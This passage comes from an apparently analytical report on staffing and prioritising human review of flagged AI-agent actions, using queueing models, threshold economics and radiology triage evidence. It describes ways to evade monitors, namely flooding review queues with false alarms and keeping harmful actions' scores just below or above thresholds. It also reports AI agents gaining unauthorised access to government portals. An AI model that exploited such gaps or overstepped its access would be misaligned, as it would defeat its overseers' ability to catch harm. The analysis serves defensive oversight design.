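That is the average time until the queue next empties, during which it will be one case longer. Treat the example's three reviewers as one person who works three times as fast, with spare capacity of 0.875 cases an hour, and suppose that each case in the system costs €1 an hour in idle agents:

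| Cases in the system | Shadow price | Lowest chance of harm worth escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1 | 0.14% |
| 10 | €13 | 0.28% |
| 50 | €58 | 0.85% |
| 100 | €115 | 1.6% |

These prices apply if the threshold returns to its usual setting after the current decision. If it keeps being adjusted to the backlog, the queue empties sooner after a surge, so the price of a place in a long queue is lower.

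### Whether the threshold must rise and fall as claimed

Wang and Rachev offer a proof that the best threshold never falls as the queue grows. The proof depends on $V$ being convex in $q$, meaning that each additional case adds at least as much to $V$ as the one before. They argue that convexity survives each step of the calculation because the controller picks the smaller of two convex functions. But the smaller of two convex functions is not always convex. For example, the smaller of $q^2$ and $(q-4)^2$ takes the values 0, 1, 4, 1, 0 as $q$ goes from 0 to 4.

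The conclusion still holds, because the two functions here are the same one shifted by a single case. Let $v$ be convex, let $a$ be the cost of automating a case and $c_h$ the cost of escalating it, and let $m(q)$ be the smaller of $a + v(q)$ and $c_h + v(q+1)$. For $m$ to be convex, $m(q) + m(q+2)$ must be at least $2m(q+1)$. Whatever the controller does at $q$ and $q+2$, consider doing each of those two things once at $q+1$:

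- If the choice at $q$ and $q+2$ is the same, the inequality follows from the convexity of $v$.
- If the controller automates at $q$ and escalates at $q+2$, the difference is $[v(q+3) - v(q+2)] - [v(q+1) - v(q)]$, which convexity makes non-negative.
- If it escalates at $q$ and automates at $q+2$, the two sides are equal.

Making the best choice at $q+1$ can only lower the cost, so $m$ is convex. Blok uses this kind of argument for a related arrival rule and lists the standard results from Koole's *Monotonicity in Markov Reward and Decision Chains* (2006). In that list, the step for completed reviews requires $V$ to rise with $q$ as well as be convex. Wang and Rachev don't mention that $V$ must rise with $q$, but their model meets this condition because a longer queue never has a lower cost.

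Wang and Rachev's result for a deteriorating monitor is weaker. When reliability drops, automating a case becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more escalations can also be expected soon, which makes places in the queue more valuable and is a reason to raise it. They prove that the threshold falls if the error cost at every score rises by at least as much as the largest increase in the shadow price. An operator can check this condition only after solving the model, because the shadow price is part of the solution.

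The paper's simulation probably fails the condition. Deterioration doubles an error cost of $50s^2$, which adds nothing at a score of zero, so the condition would require the shadow price never to rise. The threshold still falls in the simulation, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Operators can't yet rely on a general rule for when the higher error cost outweighs the higher shadow price.

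### What the simulation measured

Wang and Rachev use a simulation of 10,000 minutes of content moderation to compare a fixed threshold, one that responds only to the queue, and the optimal policy, which responds to both the queue and the monitor's reliability. Ten tasks arrive per minute, and most have low scores. The monitor stays reliable for an average of 20 minutes and then deteriorates for an average of five. Five reviewers each complete 1.2 tasks a minute. The simulation assigns a cost of 2 to each escalation and 0.5 to each minute a task spends in the queue.

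| | Fixed threshold | Responds to queue | Responds to queue and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue length | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

The paper emphasises the 55.4% saving over the fixed threshold, but its numbers are inconsistent. Five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute can complete six a minute, not the 7.5 given in the text. The text also attributes massive queues to the fixed threshold, although that policy has by far the shortest queue in the results. By Little's law, a queue of 0.22 tasks means that only about 2.6% of tasks went to reviewers, who had time for 60%.

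With the stated parameters and the Erlang C formula, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would cost about 22 a minute: 9.2 for errors, 9.7 for escalation fees and 3.3 for delay. That is less than half the cost reported for the best fixed threshold. It is also below the reported optimum, which no fixed threshold should be able to beat. The 55.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a moving threshold helps.

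The difference between the two moving thresholds is more modest. Responding to reliability as well as to the queue, rather than to the queue alone, reduced total cost by 3.5% and nearly halved the severe error rate, though Wang and Rachev don't define a severe error. The controller also had continuous information on whether the monitor had deteriorated. A real operator would have to detect this first, and a five-minute spell of deterioration could easily end before anyone noticed.

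### When flags surge

A threshold that rises with the backlog lets more cases through when the monitors are flagging the most. In the example, if a long queue raised the second monitor's threshold enough to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, its miss rate would rise from 10% to 27%. An attacker could flood the queue with false alarms, then take a harmful action that scores just below the raised threshold.

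Wang and Rachev leave this danger out because their scores have the same distribution whatever the queue length. In practice, a surge is evidence about the cases in it. If a jailbreak makes harm ten times as common, a case that scores exactly at the usual threshold has a 6% chance of being harmful instead of 0.64%. Even with 100 cases in the system, the price rule above would escalate anything with a chance of harm over 1.6%. The threshold on the monitor's score should therefore be lower than on a normal day. Raising it would be right only if the surge consisted of false alarms.

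Reviewers can usually tell an attack from a surge in false alarms quickly. If an attack made harm ten times as common, about 41% of the cases reaching people would be harmful, compared with about 3% if false alarms doubled. On average, reviewers would recognise six or seven harmful cases among the first 20 in the attack, and about one in every 40 in the false-alarm surge. An operator could wait for those first 20 decisions, which would take three reviewers less than two hours, before letting the threshold rise.

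### A ceiling, and what it costs

The more general protection is to cap the threshold, however long the queue gets. Wang and Rachev's optimal policy has no such cap. In their simulation, automating even the highest-scoring task adds a loss of at most 50 while the monitor is reliable, so the policy sends no tasks to people once one more place in the queue adds a loss of more than 48.

They introduce a ceiling separately, when they ask how much review an operator can't avoid. For each state of reliability $g$, the ceiling $\bar T(g)$ is the highest threshold that keeps the expected error cost of automated cases within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Cases above it must go to people, at a rate of $\lambda_{\min}(g)$. Weighting these rates by the share of time $\pi_g$ spent in each state gives the required capacity,

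$$\Lambda_{\text{req}} = \sum_g \pi_g\, \lambda_{\min}(g).$$

If $\Lambda_{\text{req}}$ is below what the reviewers can finish, a safe policy exists that also keeps the average queue finite. If it is above, every policy either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow without bound, so the operator has to add reviewers or refuse some tasks at the source rather than adjust the thresholds.

Even below that limit, a bad spell can leave a backlog that takes months to clear. Suppose the ceiling sends 267 cases a day to human review in normal times and 517 during bad spells, which last ten days on average and take up 5% of the time. The average is about 280 a day, and three reviewers can finish 288, so the system is stable. Yet by the end of a ten-day spell, about 2,290 cases are waiting, and a new case waits eight days. Clearing the backlog takes more than three months. With a fourth reviewer,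 the backlog would reach only about 1,330 cases and take 11 days to clear.

A less strict ceiling lets the threshold rise enough to handle such a spell. Suppose the operator lets the second monitor's threshold rise as far as the setting that normally produces 2.5% false positives, and the number of harmless cases doubles at every score. At the ceiling, people would receive about 266 cases a day, and three reviewers could keep up. However, raising the threshold that far would cause the monitor to miss about one harmful case a day until the spell ended. Once false alarms exceed about 2.2 times their normal number, the backlog grows even at the ceiling.

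Wang and Rachev's ceiling limits the average error cost over all arriving cases, so it could let a rare action with an enormous potential loss proceed without review. An operator worried about such actions can also limit the expected harm of any single case. The agent trying to send out customer records, with an expected loss of €97,000, would then have to wait for a person even with 2,000 cases in the queue.

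## Who reviews a case and in what order

After the thresholds determine which cases people see, routing determines which pool of reviewers gets each case and where it goes in their queue. These two decisions can cut a dangerous case's wait from an hour to a few minutes, or stretch it to most of a day.

### One shared pool or several teams

The broadest choice is whether software or a person reviews a case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that an automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people should review actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, that reach outside the organisation, or for which the system has low confidence.

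The operator must also decide whether reviewers share one queue. Splitting the example's four reviewers into two pairs, say one for data leaks and one for destructive commands, raises the mean wait from about 5 minutes to about 14 if each pair gets half the cases.

Expertise can make up for this delay. Specialists who needed 12 minutes a case instead of 15 would have about the same mean wait as the shared pool. Specialists might also be more accurate. If they recognised 90% of the harmful cases they read instead of 80%, they would catch 15.4 harmful outputs a day instead of 13.7. That improvement is well worth nine extra minutes of waiting if the harm builds up over days, but probably not if the damage is complete within a quarter of an hour.

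A change in the mix of cases can lengthen waits much more. If leaks rose to 70% of all cases and the total stayed the same, cases would wait an average of about four and a half hours for the pair that handles leaks and about three minutes for the other pair. Letting each pair take cases from the other's queue when its own is empty would avoid most of this delay, and would be worthwhile if a non-specialist's review is better than a long wait.

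Some operators divide the queue for fairness rather than expertise. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024), content-moderation systems typically assign posts to reviewers at random to keep the mental workload fair. Each reviewer then has a private queue, and with four reviewers the wait in the example would be 34 minutes. An operator could instead keep one queue and share out the distressing cases as reviewers become free.

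### Strict priority classes

When reviewers take cases in order of arrival, harmful and harmless cases wait equally long. In the example, the average wait with three reviewers is an hour. With strict priority classes, a free reviewer takes the oldest case from the highest-priority class that has cases waiting.

Suppose the top class contains the cases that would have reached people even if the second monitor's threshold had been at its 1% false-positive setting. That is 64 of the 267 daily cases, including 13.8 of the 17.1 harmful ones. If reviews take equally long in every class and reviewers finish one case before starting another, the mean wait in class $k$ is

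$$W_k = \frac{W_0}{(1-\sigma_{k-1})(1-\sigma_k)}, \qquad W_0 = \frac{C}{N\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the share of the team's capacity used by class $k$ and all higher classes, with $\sigma_0 = 0$, and $C$ is the Erlang C probability that every reviewer is busy. $W_0$ is the average time until a reviewer is free for a case with nobody ahead of it, 4.3 minutes in the example. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give a version for one reviewer that allows review times to differ between classes. (Their separate equation for just two classes, as printed, leaves out the wait while the reviewer finishes a low-priority case, so the general version is safer.)

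The top class uses 22% of capacity and the two classes together use 93%. Top-class cases therefore wait 5.6 minutes on average and the rest wait 76. The mean over all cases is still an hour, but the mean for harmful cases falls to 19 minutes. With four reviewers, giving the top class priority helps much less, cutting its wait from 5 minutes to about 2.

Reviewers could also set aside a lower-class case as soon as a top-class one arrives. The top class would then wait about 12 seconds on average, and the rest about 78 minutes. This assumes that a reviewer can resume exactly where they stopped, which is doubtful halfway through a long agent session.

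### Harm per hour of delay

The best order depends on how much harm each hour of delay adds and how long each review takes. Suppose case A adds 2 units of harm an hour and takes 20 minutes to review, while case B adds 1 unit an hour and takes 5 minutes.

| Order | A is finished after | B is finished after | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.08 units |
| B first | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.92 units |

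B should go first, even though A does harm twice as fast. Reviewing A first holds B up for 20 minutes, which costs 0.33 units, while reviewing B first holds A up for only 5 minutes, which costs 0.17. More generally, case $i$ should precede case $j$ if

$$\frac{c_i}{t_i} > \frac{c_j}{t_j},$$

where $c$ is the harm per hour of delay and $t$ is the review time. Since $1/t$ is the rate $\mu$ at which a reviewer finishes such cases, this is known as the c-mu rule. With times in hours, the index $c\mu$ is 6 for A and 12 for B.

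Nobody knows in advance which cases are harmful, so $c$ has to be an expected value: the probability that the case is harmful times the harm that each hour of delay would add if it were. The budget rule for thresholds used the total loss instead, which can be very different. A leak that ended an hour ago may have done enormous damage, but if further delay adds little to it, a smaller leak that is still running should be reviewed first.

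When actions are held until they are reviewed, the most suspicious cases may no longer come first. A held action does no harm while it waits, so delay mainly wastes the agent's time. Under the c-mu rule, quick reviews of valuable work then take priority over the most suspicious cases. Suspicious cases become urgent again if the same agent can still take other actions.

*Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which the rule minimises the long-run cost of delay. These are that there is a single server, cases arrive at random at a constant average rate, review times are exponentially distributed, and each waiting case costs a known, constant amount per hour. A busy team behaves much like a single server, but the other conditions can be far from true. For instance, if an operator can predict a wave of urgent cases, it may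 be better to leave a reviewer idle than to let them start a two-hour investigation, but the c-mu rule never leaves a reviewer idle while a case is waiting.

### Harm that comes at a deadline

Some harms grow faster the longer a case waits. Van Mieghem (1995), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, generalised the rule to cover them by replacing the constant $c$ with the current harm per hour from the oldest case in each class. He proved that this keeps total harm close to the lowest possible when the system runs near full capacity, provided that each extra hour of delay does at least as much harm as the one before.

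With more spare capacity, the generalised rule can do badly. Li and colleagues consider cases that cost nothing until a deadline and a lot per hour afterwards. The generalised rule gives such a case priority only once it has missed its deadline. Their alternative uses the expected cost a little later,

$$\mu_i\, E[c_i(a+X)],$$

where $a$ is the case's age and $X$ is an exponential random time with mean $1/(\mu_i-\lambda_i)$. The busier the class, the further ahead the rule looks. If a reviewer finishes four cases an hour and two of this class arrive per hour, a case an hour before its deadline already has 14% of the priority it would have afterwards. With three arrivals an hour, it has 37%. In Li and colleagues' simulations this rule beat the existing ones, though they don't claim that it is optimal.

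Even this version assumes that a late case keeps getting worse. If the harm comes all at once, review after the deadline may be worthless. Suppose one reviewer has three cases like B, plus a payment an agent has scheduled to go out in 30 minutes. Reviewing the payment takes 20 minutes, and 10 units are lost if nobody stops it.

| Order | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Three B cases, then the payment | 10.5 units |
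| Payment, then three B cases | 1.5 units |
| Two B cases, payment, last B case | 0.83 units |

A rule based on current harm produces the first order, because the payment does no harm until it is sent. In the best order, the payment review starts after 10 minutes, the last possible moment. Real review times vary, so the operator should start that review earlier and accept slightly more harm from the B cases.

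### When the score is wrong

In the example with two priority classes, 3.3 harmful cases a day score too low for the top class. They wait 76 minutes on average, compared with 60 if there were no priorities.

Using more priority classes can reduce the average damage. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (Van der Zee and Theil, 1961) proposed a middle group for cases that nobody can classify with certainty. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) studied customers of two types, one more urgent than the other, whose type the service can only estimate. It showed that if the damage from waiting grows at a constant rate, ranking customers by their probability of being the urgent type results in less average damage than sorting them into any finite number of classes.

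The next table applies this to three reviewers in the example. All cases take the same time to review, and all harmful ones do harm at the same rate, so the c-mu rule means reviewing the highest-scoring cases first. The middle class contains cases between the 1% and 2.5% settings.

| Order of review | Mean wait of harmful cases | Mean wait of the lowest-ranked cases | Harmful cases a day that can expect to wait longer than in arrival order |
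|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | none |
| Two classes | 19 minutes | 76 minutes | 3.3 |
| Three classes | 14 minutes | 116 minutes | 1.3 |
| Full ranking by score | 12 minutes | almost 14 hours | 0.4 |

Full ranking has the best average but by far the longest delays for the lowest-ranked cases. Those delays matter more if harm grows faster the longer a case waits. In a simulation where costs grew with the square of the waiting time, Argon and Ziya found that ranking by probability performed poorly, while two classes and an extension of the generalised c-mu rule did well. Full ranking also helps an attacker who can keep a harmful action's score just above the threshold, because the monitor flags the action but nobody looks at it until the next day.

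An operator can correct for errors that follow a known pattern. Suppose a real leak does 10 units of harm an hour and a destructive command does 5, but only 20% of the cases that a monitor labels as leaks are real, compared with 60% of those it labels as destructive. Ranking by label puts leaks first, but the expected harm is 2 units an hour for a case labelled as a leak and 3 for one labelled as destructive. If reviews take equally long, the cases labelled as destructive should therefore go first. Lee and colleagues prove that a correction of this kind is close to optimal when a queue is near full capacity and harm grows faster the longer a case waits. In their simulated moderation queue with ten classes, it also outperformed the best of 672 configurations of a system that learned the order by trial and error.

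Developers may do better still by training a model to choose a case's place in the queue directly. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* describes an algorithm that assigns an X-ray's priority from the image without first diagnosing the disease. On a sample of 112,120 chest X-rays, it reduced total waiting costs by more than 30% compared with diagnosing first. This makes sense because confusing two equally urgent diseases doesn't change an X-ray's priority, but a model trained to diagnose may learn to avoid that mistake and make a more serious one instead.

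Human sorting is harder to justify when a team is busy. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) examines services where staff must investigate a case to find out how important it is. A monitor's score takes none of the reviewers' time, but if the example's three reviewers spent one extra minute sorting each case, the mean wait for a case would rise from one hour to about eight.

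### Waiting times gained and lost in radiology

Hospitals have used AI to reorder radiology queues for years, so they offer some of the best evidence on setting review priorities. The software flags scans that may show an urgent condition, and radiologists read those first. The numbers may not transfer to AI monitoring, because harmful outputs are much rarer than urgent findings and may be deliberately disguised.

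Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The table shows how long reports took for patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding.

| Order of reading | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
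| AI priority, 5% false positives, 18% misses | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI priority, 20% false positives, 5% misses | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| AI priority with 5% false positives and a maximum wait | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Perfect AI | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

The average wait for a report on a collapsed lung more than halved, but the longest wait rose by about a third. A threshold that missed fewer collapsed lungs didn't shorten the longest waits, probably because the cases it still missed were queued behind more false alarms. Patients with normal X-rays also waited longer for their reports, 114 minutes on average instead of 80.

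Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated a queue of brain scans with three urgent conditions and software for only two of them. Patients with the third condition waited longer than they would have without the software, even though the researchers ranked it as more urgent than one of the other two. A monitoring pipeline could have the same problem if it scores leaks and destructive commands well but has no good score for slow sabotage. The researchers have not yet confirmed their multi-condition model with hospital data.

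Real hospitals have also seen gains, mainly when they were busy. Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* describes a study of more than 11,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs at the University of Chicago. After the hospital introduced triage software, average turnaround fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. At other times it fell only from 44.8 to 42 minutes, which was not a significant difference. The example shows a similar pattern, with priorities saving the top class nearly an hour when there are three reviewers and about 3 minutes when there are four.

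Larger improvements may come from something other than the order of review. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order and later reread them with AI triage. Mean turnaround, measured from the start of a session, fell from 876 to 82 minutes. But for the second reading, the radiologists also had a tool that drafted reports, which cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to about half a minute. Turnaround fell by 89% even for normal X-rays, which triage sends to the back, so most of the gain must have come from faster work. Triage probably helped the critical cases as well. Their turnaround was 81% of the average before the change and 51% afterwards, though there were only 28 of them.

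### Cases that never reach the front

Strict priorities can leave a low-ranked case waiting indefinitely, which queueing theorists call starvation. In the example, correlated false alarms could send 517 cases a day to three reviewers who can finish 288 between them. If the reviewers always took the highest-scoring case next, they would never get to the lowest-scoring 44% of cases.

The usual remedy is to raise a case's priority as it ages. Baltruschat and colleagues set a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moved to the front of the list. This cut the longest time for a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 979 minutes and added only 3 minutes to the average. Their simulated radiologists also emptied the list once a day, which an overloaded review team could not do.

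Under the assumptions of the c-mu rule, ageing, which raises a case's priority as it waits, increases total harm. Harm grows at a steady rate, so a case benefits no more from immediate review when it is old than when it was new. Ageing is worthwhile if harm accelerates or if the operator doesn't fully trust the score. If the score wrongly ranks a case low, ageing limits the damage by moving the case up the queue as it waits.

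An age limit doesn't add capacity, however. Suppose the overloaded team moves every case that has waited 24 hours to the front. On the second day, 229 old cases fill most of the 288 places, leaving 59 for new ones. By the third day, the old cases alone exceed capacity, and new urgent cases wait behind them. A safer rule would give every tenth review to the oldest case and assign the rest by priority. The operator would still need a default for cases that nobody reviews.

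### Ranking the monitoring work itself

Priorities also apply to decisions about what to monitor. *R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) proposes sorting possible routes to harm into four monitoring tiers. The tier depends on how severe the consequences are, how widely they could spread, how well the safeguards have been tested, how current the evidence is, and whether detection is fast enough. A route with serious consequences goes into the top tier if its safeguards are poorly tested, its evidence is out of date, or harm could start before anyone detects it. By default, the top tier gets a daily check of its signals and a weekly human review, while the bottom tier gets a monthly check and an annual review.

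When there is more monitoring work than capacity, the operator prioritizes it by tier, then by severity, then by how widely the harm could spread. Unlike the c-mu rule, this order ignores how long the work takes. One top-tier item that needs ten hours comes before ten second-tier items that need an hour each, even if those ten would prevent more harm in total. The benefit is that the operator doesn't have to put a number on harms that are hard to measure.

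R-BED reserves part of the capacity for random audits, which the operator draws without regard to tier. This protects against a ranking that is wrong from the start, because a route that nobody monitors produces no signals to raise its tier. The audits can add substantial delay when a team is busy. If the example's three reviewers spent 5% of their capacity on audits, about 14 cases a day, and gave them the same priority as flagged cases, the mean wait would rise from one hour to about three and a half. Auditing only when the queue is empty would cause much less delay, but audits would then stop during a surge, when the monitors may be least reliable.

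Unfunded work goes on a list for the organisation's governance committee. It keeps its tier, so a staff shortage can't make a dangerous route look less dangerous. Srivastava calls it an untested hypothesis that this way of allocating effort prevents more harm than the alternatives.

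## Whether review comes in time

Reviewers in the example recognise 13.7 harmful outputs a day, including some that had done their damage before anyone opened them. Whether a catch prevents harm depends on how long the whole process takes and how fast the harm happens.

### From action to intervention

Under after-the-fact review, four delays separate an action from an intervention:

$$D = D_{\text{mon}} + D_{\text{wait}} + D_{\text{rev}} + D_{\text{act}}.$$

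$D_{\text{mon}}$ is the monitors' latency, including any time a record sits unread before they run. $D_{\text{wait}}$ is the wait for a reviewer, and $D_{\text{rev}}$ is the time the review takes. $D_{\text{act}}$ is the time it takes to carry out the decision, such as by revoking a key or phoning a server's owner. An intervention is in time if $D < Y$, where $Y$ is the harm window.

Turnaround time covers only the two middle terms. If an operator runs the monitors in hourly batches, a case is already half an hour old on average when it enters the queue, and queue statistics leave out that delay.

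How long reviewers have to prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. They can't stop an email once the agent has sent it, but they can cancel a scheduled payment until it goes out, and they can fix a hidden flaw in a program before anyone installs the program.

For agents, it can make more sense to count steps than minutes. *StepSafe* (2026) scores monitors on agent runs in which researchers have marked the harmful step. Its detection scores count a run as flagged if the monitor intervenes at any step, but its attack success rate only credits interventions at or before the harmful step. Human review is slow on this scale. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes 450 steps in 75 minutes, the average turnaround with three reviewers in the example.

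### Deriving timely recall

Let $R$ be the plain recall of the pipeline, 68.4% in the example. Then

$$\text{timely recall} = R \times P(D < Y \mid \text{harmful and caught}).$$

A model that reports only $R$ silently sets this probability to 1.

Calculating the probability requires a distribution for the windows. Suppose they are exponential with mean $1/\delta$, so that a window is still open after $d$ hours with probability $e^{-\delta d}$. If windows are unrelated to delays, the chance of being in time is the average of this quantity over all delays,

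$$P(D < Y) = E\!\left[e^{-\delta D}\right],$$

and if the four delays are also independent of one another, it splits into one factor for each. The Erlang model of the queue supplies the two middle factors:

$$E\!\left[e^{-\delta D_{\text{wait}}}\right] = 1 - C + C\,\frac{N\mu - \lambda}{N\mu - \lambda + \delta}, \qquad E\!\left[e^{-\delta D_{\text{rev}}}\right] = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \delta}.$$

As before, $N$ is the number of reviewers, $\mu$ the number of cases each finishes per hour, $\lambda$ the number that arrive per hour, and $C$ the probability that an arriving case has to wait. A share $1-C$ of cases goes straight to a reviewer. For the others, the wait ends at rate $N\mu-\lambda$ and the window closes at rate $\delta$, so the wait ends first with probability $(N\mu-\lambda)/(N\mu-\lambda+\delta)$. If the window is still open when the review starts, the review finishes in time with probability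 $\mu/(\mu+\delta)$.

If the mean window is two hours, $\delta = 0.5$ per hour. For now, the calculation leaves out the monitors' latency and the time to act. With three reviewers, $C$ is 0.866 and the spare capacity $N\mu-\lambda$ is 0.873 cases an hour. The probability that the window is still open when the review begins is $0.134 + 0.866 \times 0.873/1.373 = 68.5\%$. Multiplying by $4/4.5$ to account for the review time gives a 60.9% probability that it is still open when the review ends.

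| | Three reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Window still open when review begins | 68.5% | 96.1% |
| Window still open when review ends | 60.9% | 85.4% |
| Timely recall | 42% | 58% |
| Harmful outputs caught in time per day | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Harmful outputs caught too late per day | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Both columns use the same monitors and have the same plain recall of 68.4%. With three reviewers, the mean turnaround of 75 minutes is well below the mean window of two hours. But 22% of these windows close within half an hour, and some cases wait for several hours, so comparing the averages would not show that some reviews come too late.

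The calculation treats each case as either prevented or not, but some harms build up gradually. If the harm from an action arrives at a rate that declines as $e^{-\delta t}$, a share $e^{-\delta d}$ of it has yet to occur after $d$ hours. The 60.9% is then also the average share of the harm that reviewers can still prevent in the cases they recognise.

### Fixed windows and immediate harm

If every window has the same length $y$, the chance that review comes in time is the share of delays shorter than $y$. Fixing the length changes the result a good deal, even when the mean window stays at two hours.

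| Harm window | Timely recall, three reviewers | Timely recall, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean two hours | 42% | 58% |
| Exactly two hours | 55% | 68% |
| Exactly 30 minutes | 20% | 53% |
| None, because harm is immediate | 0% | 0% |

With four reviewers and a fixed window of two hours, nearly every catch is in time. Exponentially distributed windows with the same mean include many short ones, which account for most of the late catches. To estimate timely recall, an operator therefore needs to know how many harms happen within minutes, which is hard to infer from the average window.

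When an action causes immediate harm, the pipeline can prevent that harm only by holding the action until someone decides whether to allow it. Without a hold, adding reviewers does not prevent the harm, though the pipeline may still be useful for finding the account responsible or fixing the monitor.

### Which delay to cut

With exponential windows, the fourth reviewer adds about 17 percentage points of timely recall and the fifth adds less than two. Even with unlimited reviewers, timely recall would reach only 61%, because each case would still take 15 minutes to review. If three reviewers could review each case in 10 minutes without making more mistakes, timely recall would be about 62%, since faster reviews also shorten the queue.

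Prioritising cases helps almost as much as adding a fourth reviewer. With three reviewers, putting the 64 highest-scoring cases each day into a top-priority class, as in the earlier example, raises timely recall from 42% to about 54%.

Another option is to suspend the agent as soon as a reviewer opens its case. Review time then no longer adds to the delay, and timely recall rises to 47% with three reviewers and 66% with four, provided that suspending the agent stops the harm. This also interrupts about 250 harmless cases a day for 15 minutes each.

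Each fixed 15-minute delay, whether in the queue or outside it, reduces timely recall by about 12% of its value. An extra 15 minutes split between the monitors and the people who carry out decisions would lower timely recall to 37% with three reviewers and 52% with four. An operator with four reviewers would gain more by removing those 15 minutes than by hiring a fifth reviewer.

Limiting review to office hours is worse than any of these. If reviewers work from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays while traffic stays constant, about a third of the windows are still open when the office is next staffed. Timely recall then can't exceed about 20%, however large the team is.

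### When delays and windows are related

The formula assumes that harmful cases take as long to review as harmless ones. They may well take longer, because a reviewer who suspects sabotage has to reconstruct what the agent did before shutting down someone's work. Suppose harmless cases take 12 minutes on average and harmful ones an hour. The average over all cases is still 15 minutes, so the usual staffing calculation doesn't change. But the factor for the review falls from 89% to 67% for harmful cases, which cuts timely recall to 31% with three reviewers and 44% with four. More varied review times would also lengthen the queue, lowering timely recall further.

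Harmful runs could also be quicker to review than harmless ones, because one glaring command can be enough to show that a run is harmful, whereas clearing a run means checking all of it. An operator can find out by recording review times separately for confirmed harmful cases.

A second assumption is that a case's harm window doesn't depend on how long the queue is when the case arrives. An attack can easily violate this assumption, because a burst of fast, automated harm both fills the queue and leaves little time to respond. In a simple example, half of all harmful cases are delayed by 10 minutes and the other half by three hours, while half have a harm window of 30 minutes and the other half have a window of four hours.

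| How delays and windows combine | Share of catches in time |
|---|---|
| Long delays fall on the cases with long windows | 100% |
| No relation | 75% |
| Long delays fall on the cases with short windows | 50% |

The average delay and the average window are identical in all three rows. Multiplying the separate distributions of delay and window always gives the middle row, so a model needs records that pair each harmful case's delay with an estimate of its window. Without them, the operator can still calculate timely recall separately for normal days and surges. The operator should weight the average of the two by harmful cases, not days, because one bad day may have more harmful cases than a quiet month.

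### Delays that companies have reported

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, sees everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The more severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes. As worded, this figure covers the automatic check and the handover to people, but not the wait for a reviewer, the review or the time to act on the decision. If 30 minutes passed before each case entered the example's queue, timely recall would be 32% with three reviewers and 45% with four.

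Some delays have been far longer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June. The most serious case involved a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Medicare portal, 2026 | Date (Australian time) | Days since the event |
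|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |

The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That was 97 days after it happened. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) dates OpenAI's admission to the same month.

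OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching old training and evaluation runs. Most of the 54 days therefore belong to $D_{\text{mon}}$, the time before a case reaches any reviewer, and a dashboard of queue times would have looked normal throughout. Two incidents that became public can't establish how long detection usually takes, but they show that the first and last terms of the delay can be much larger than the two that queueing theory covers.

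### Holding actions until someone decides

Blocking review seems to remove the problem, because an action can't do harm while it is held for review. In the example, it would bring timely recall back to 68.4% with either three or four reviewers. The method is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that 15 production systems, five academic designs and four plugins each had at least one mechanism that pauses an agent for a person's decision.

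Blocking also delays harmless work. With three reviewers, about 250 harmless actions a day would each wait an average of 75 minutes, or about 310 hours in total. Blocking stops 5.4 more harmful outputs a day than after-the-fact review, so the delay is 58 hours for each extra harmful output stopped. With four reviewers, the total delay falls to 84 hours a day, or 42 hours for each extra harmful output stopped.

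If a harmful output causes a loss of €10,000, as in the threshold example, blocking is worthwhile with three reviewers if an hour's delay costs less than about €170. An idle agent probably costs much less than that, but a team of engineers waiting for the agent to repair a broken website could cost far more.

The monitors also have to finish before an action can run. If the first monitor takes two seconds per output, 100,000 outputs a day add up to about 56 hours of waiting, a delay that would go unnoticed if the outputs were reviewed after the fact.

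Blocking can also lower recall if people approve hastily to get work moving again. If haste reduced the share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise from 80% to 60%, blocking review would stop 51% of harmful outputs, while four unhurried reviewers would catch 58% in time without blocking. The two methods would stop the same share if reviewers under blocking recognised about 68% of harmful cases.

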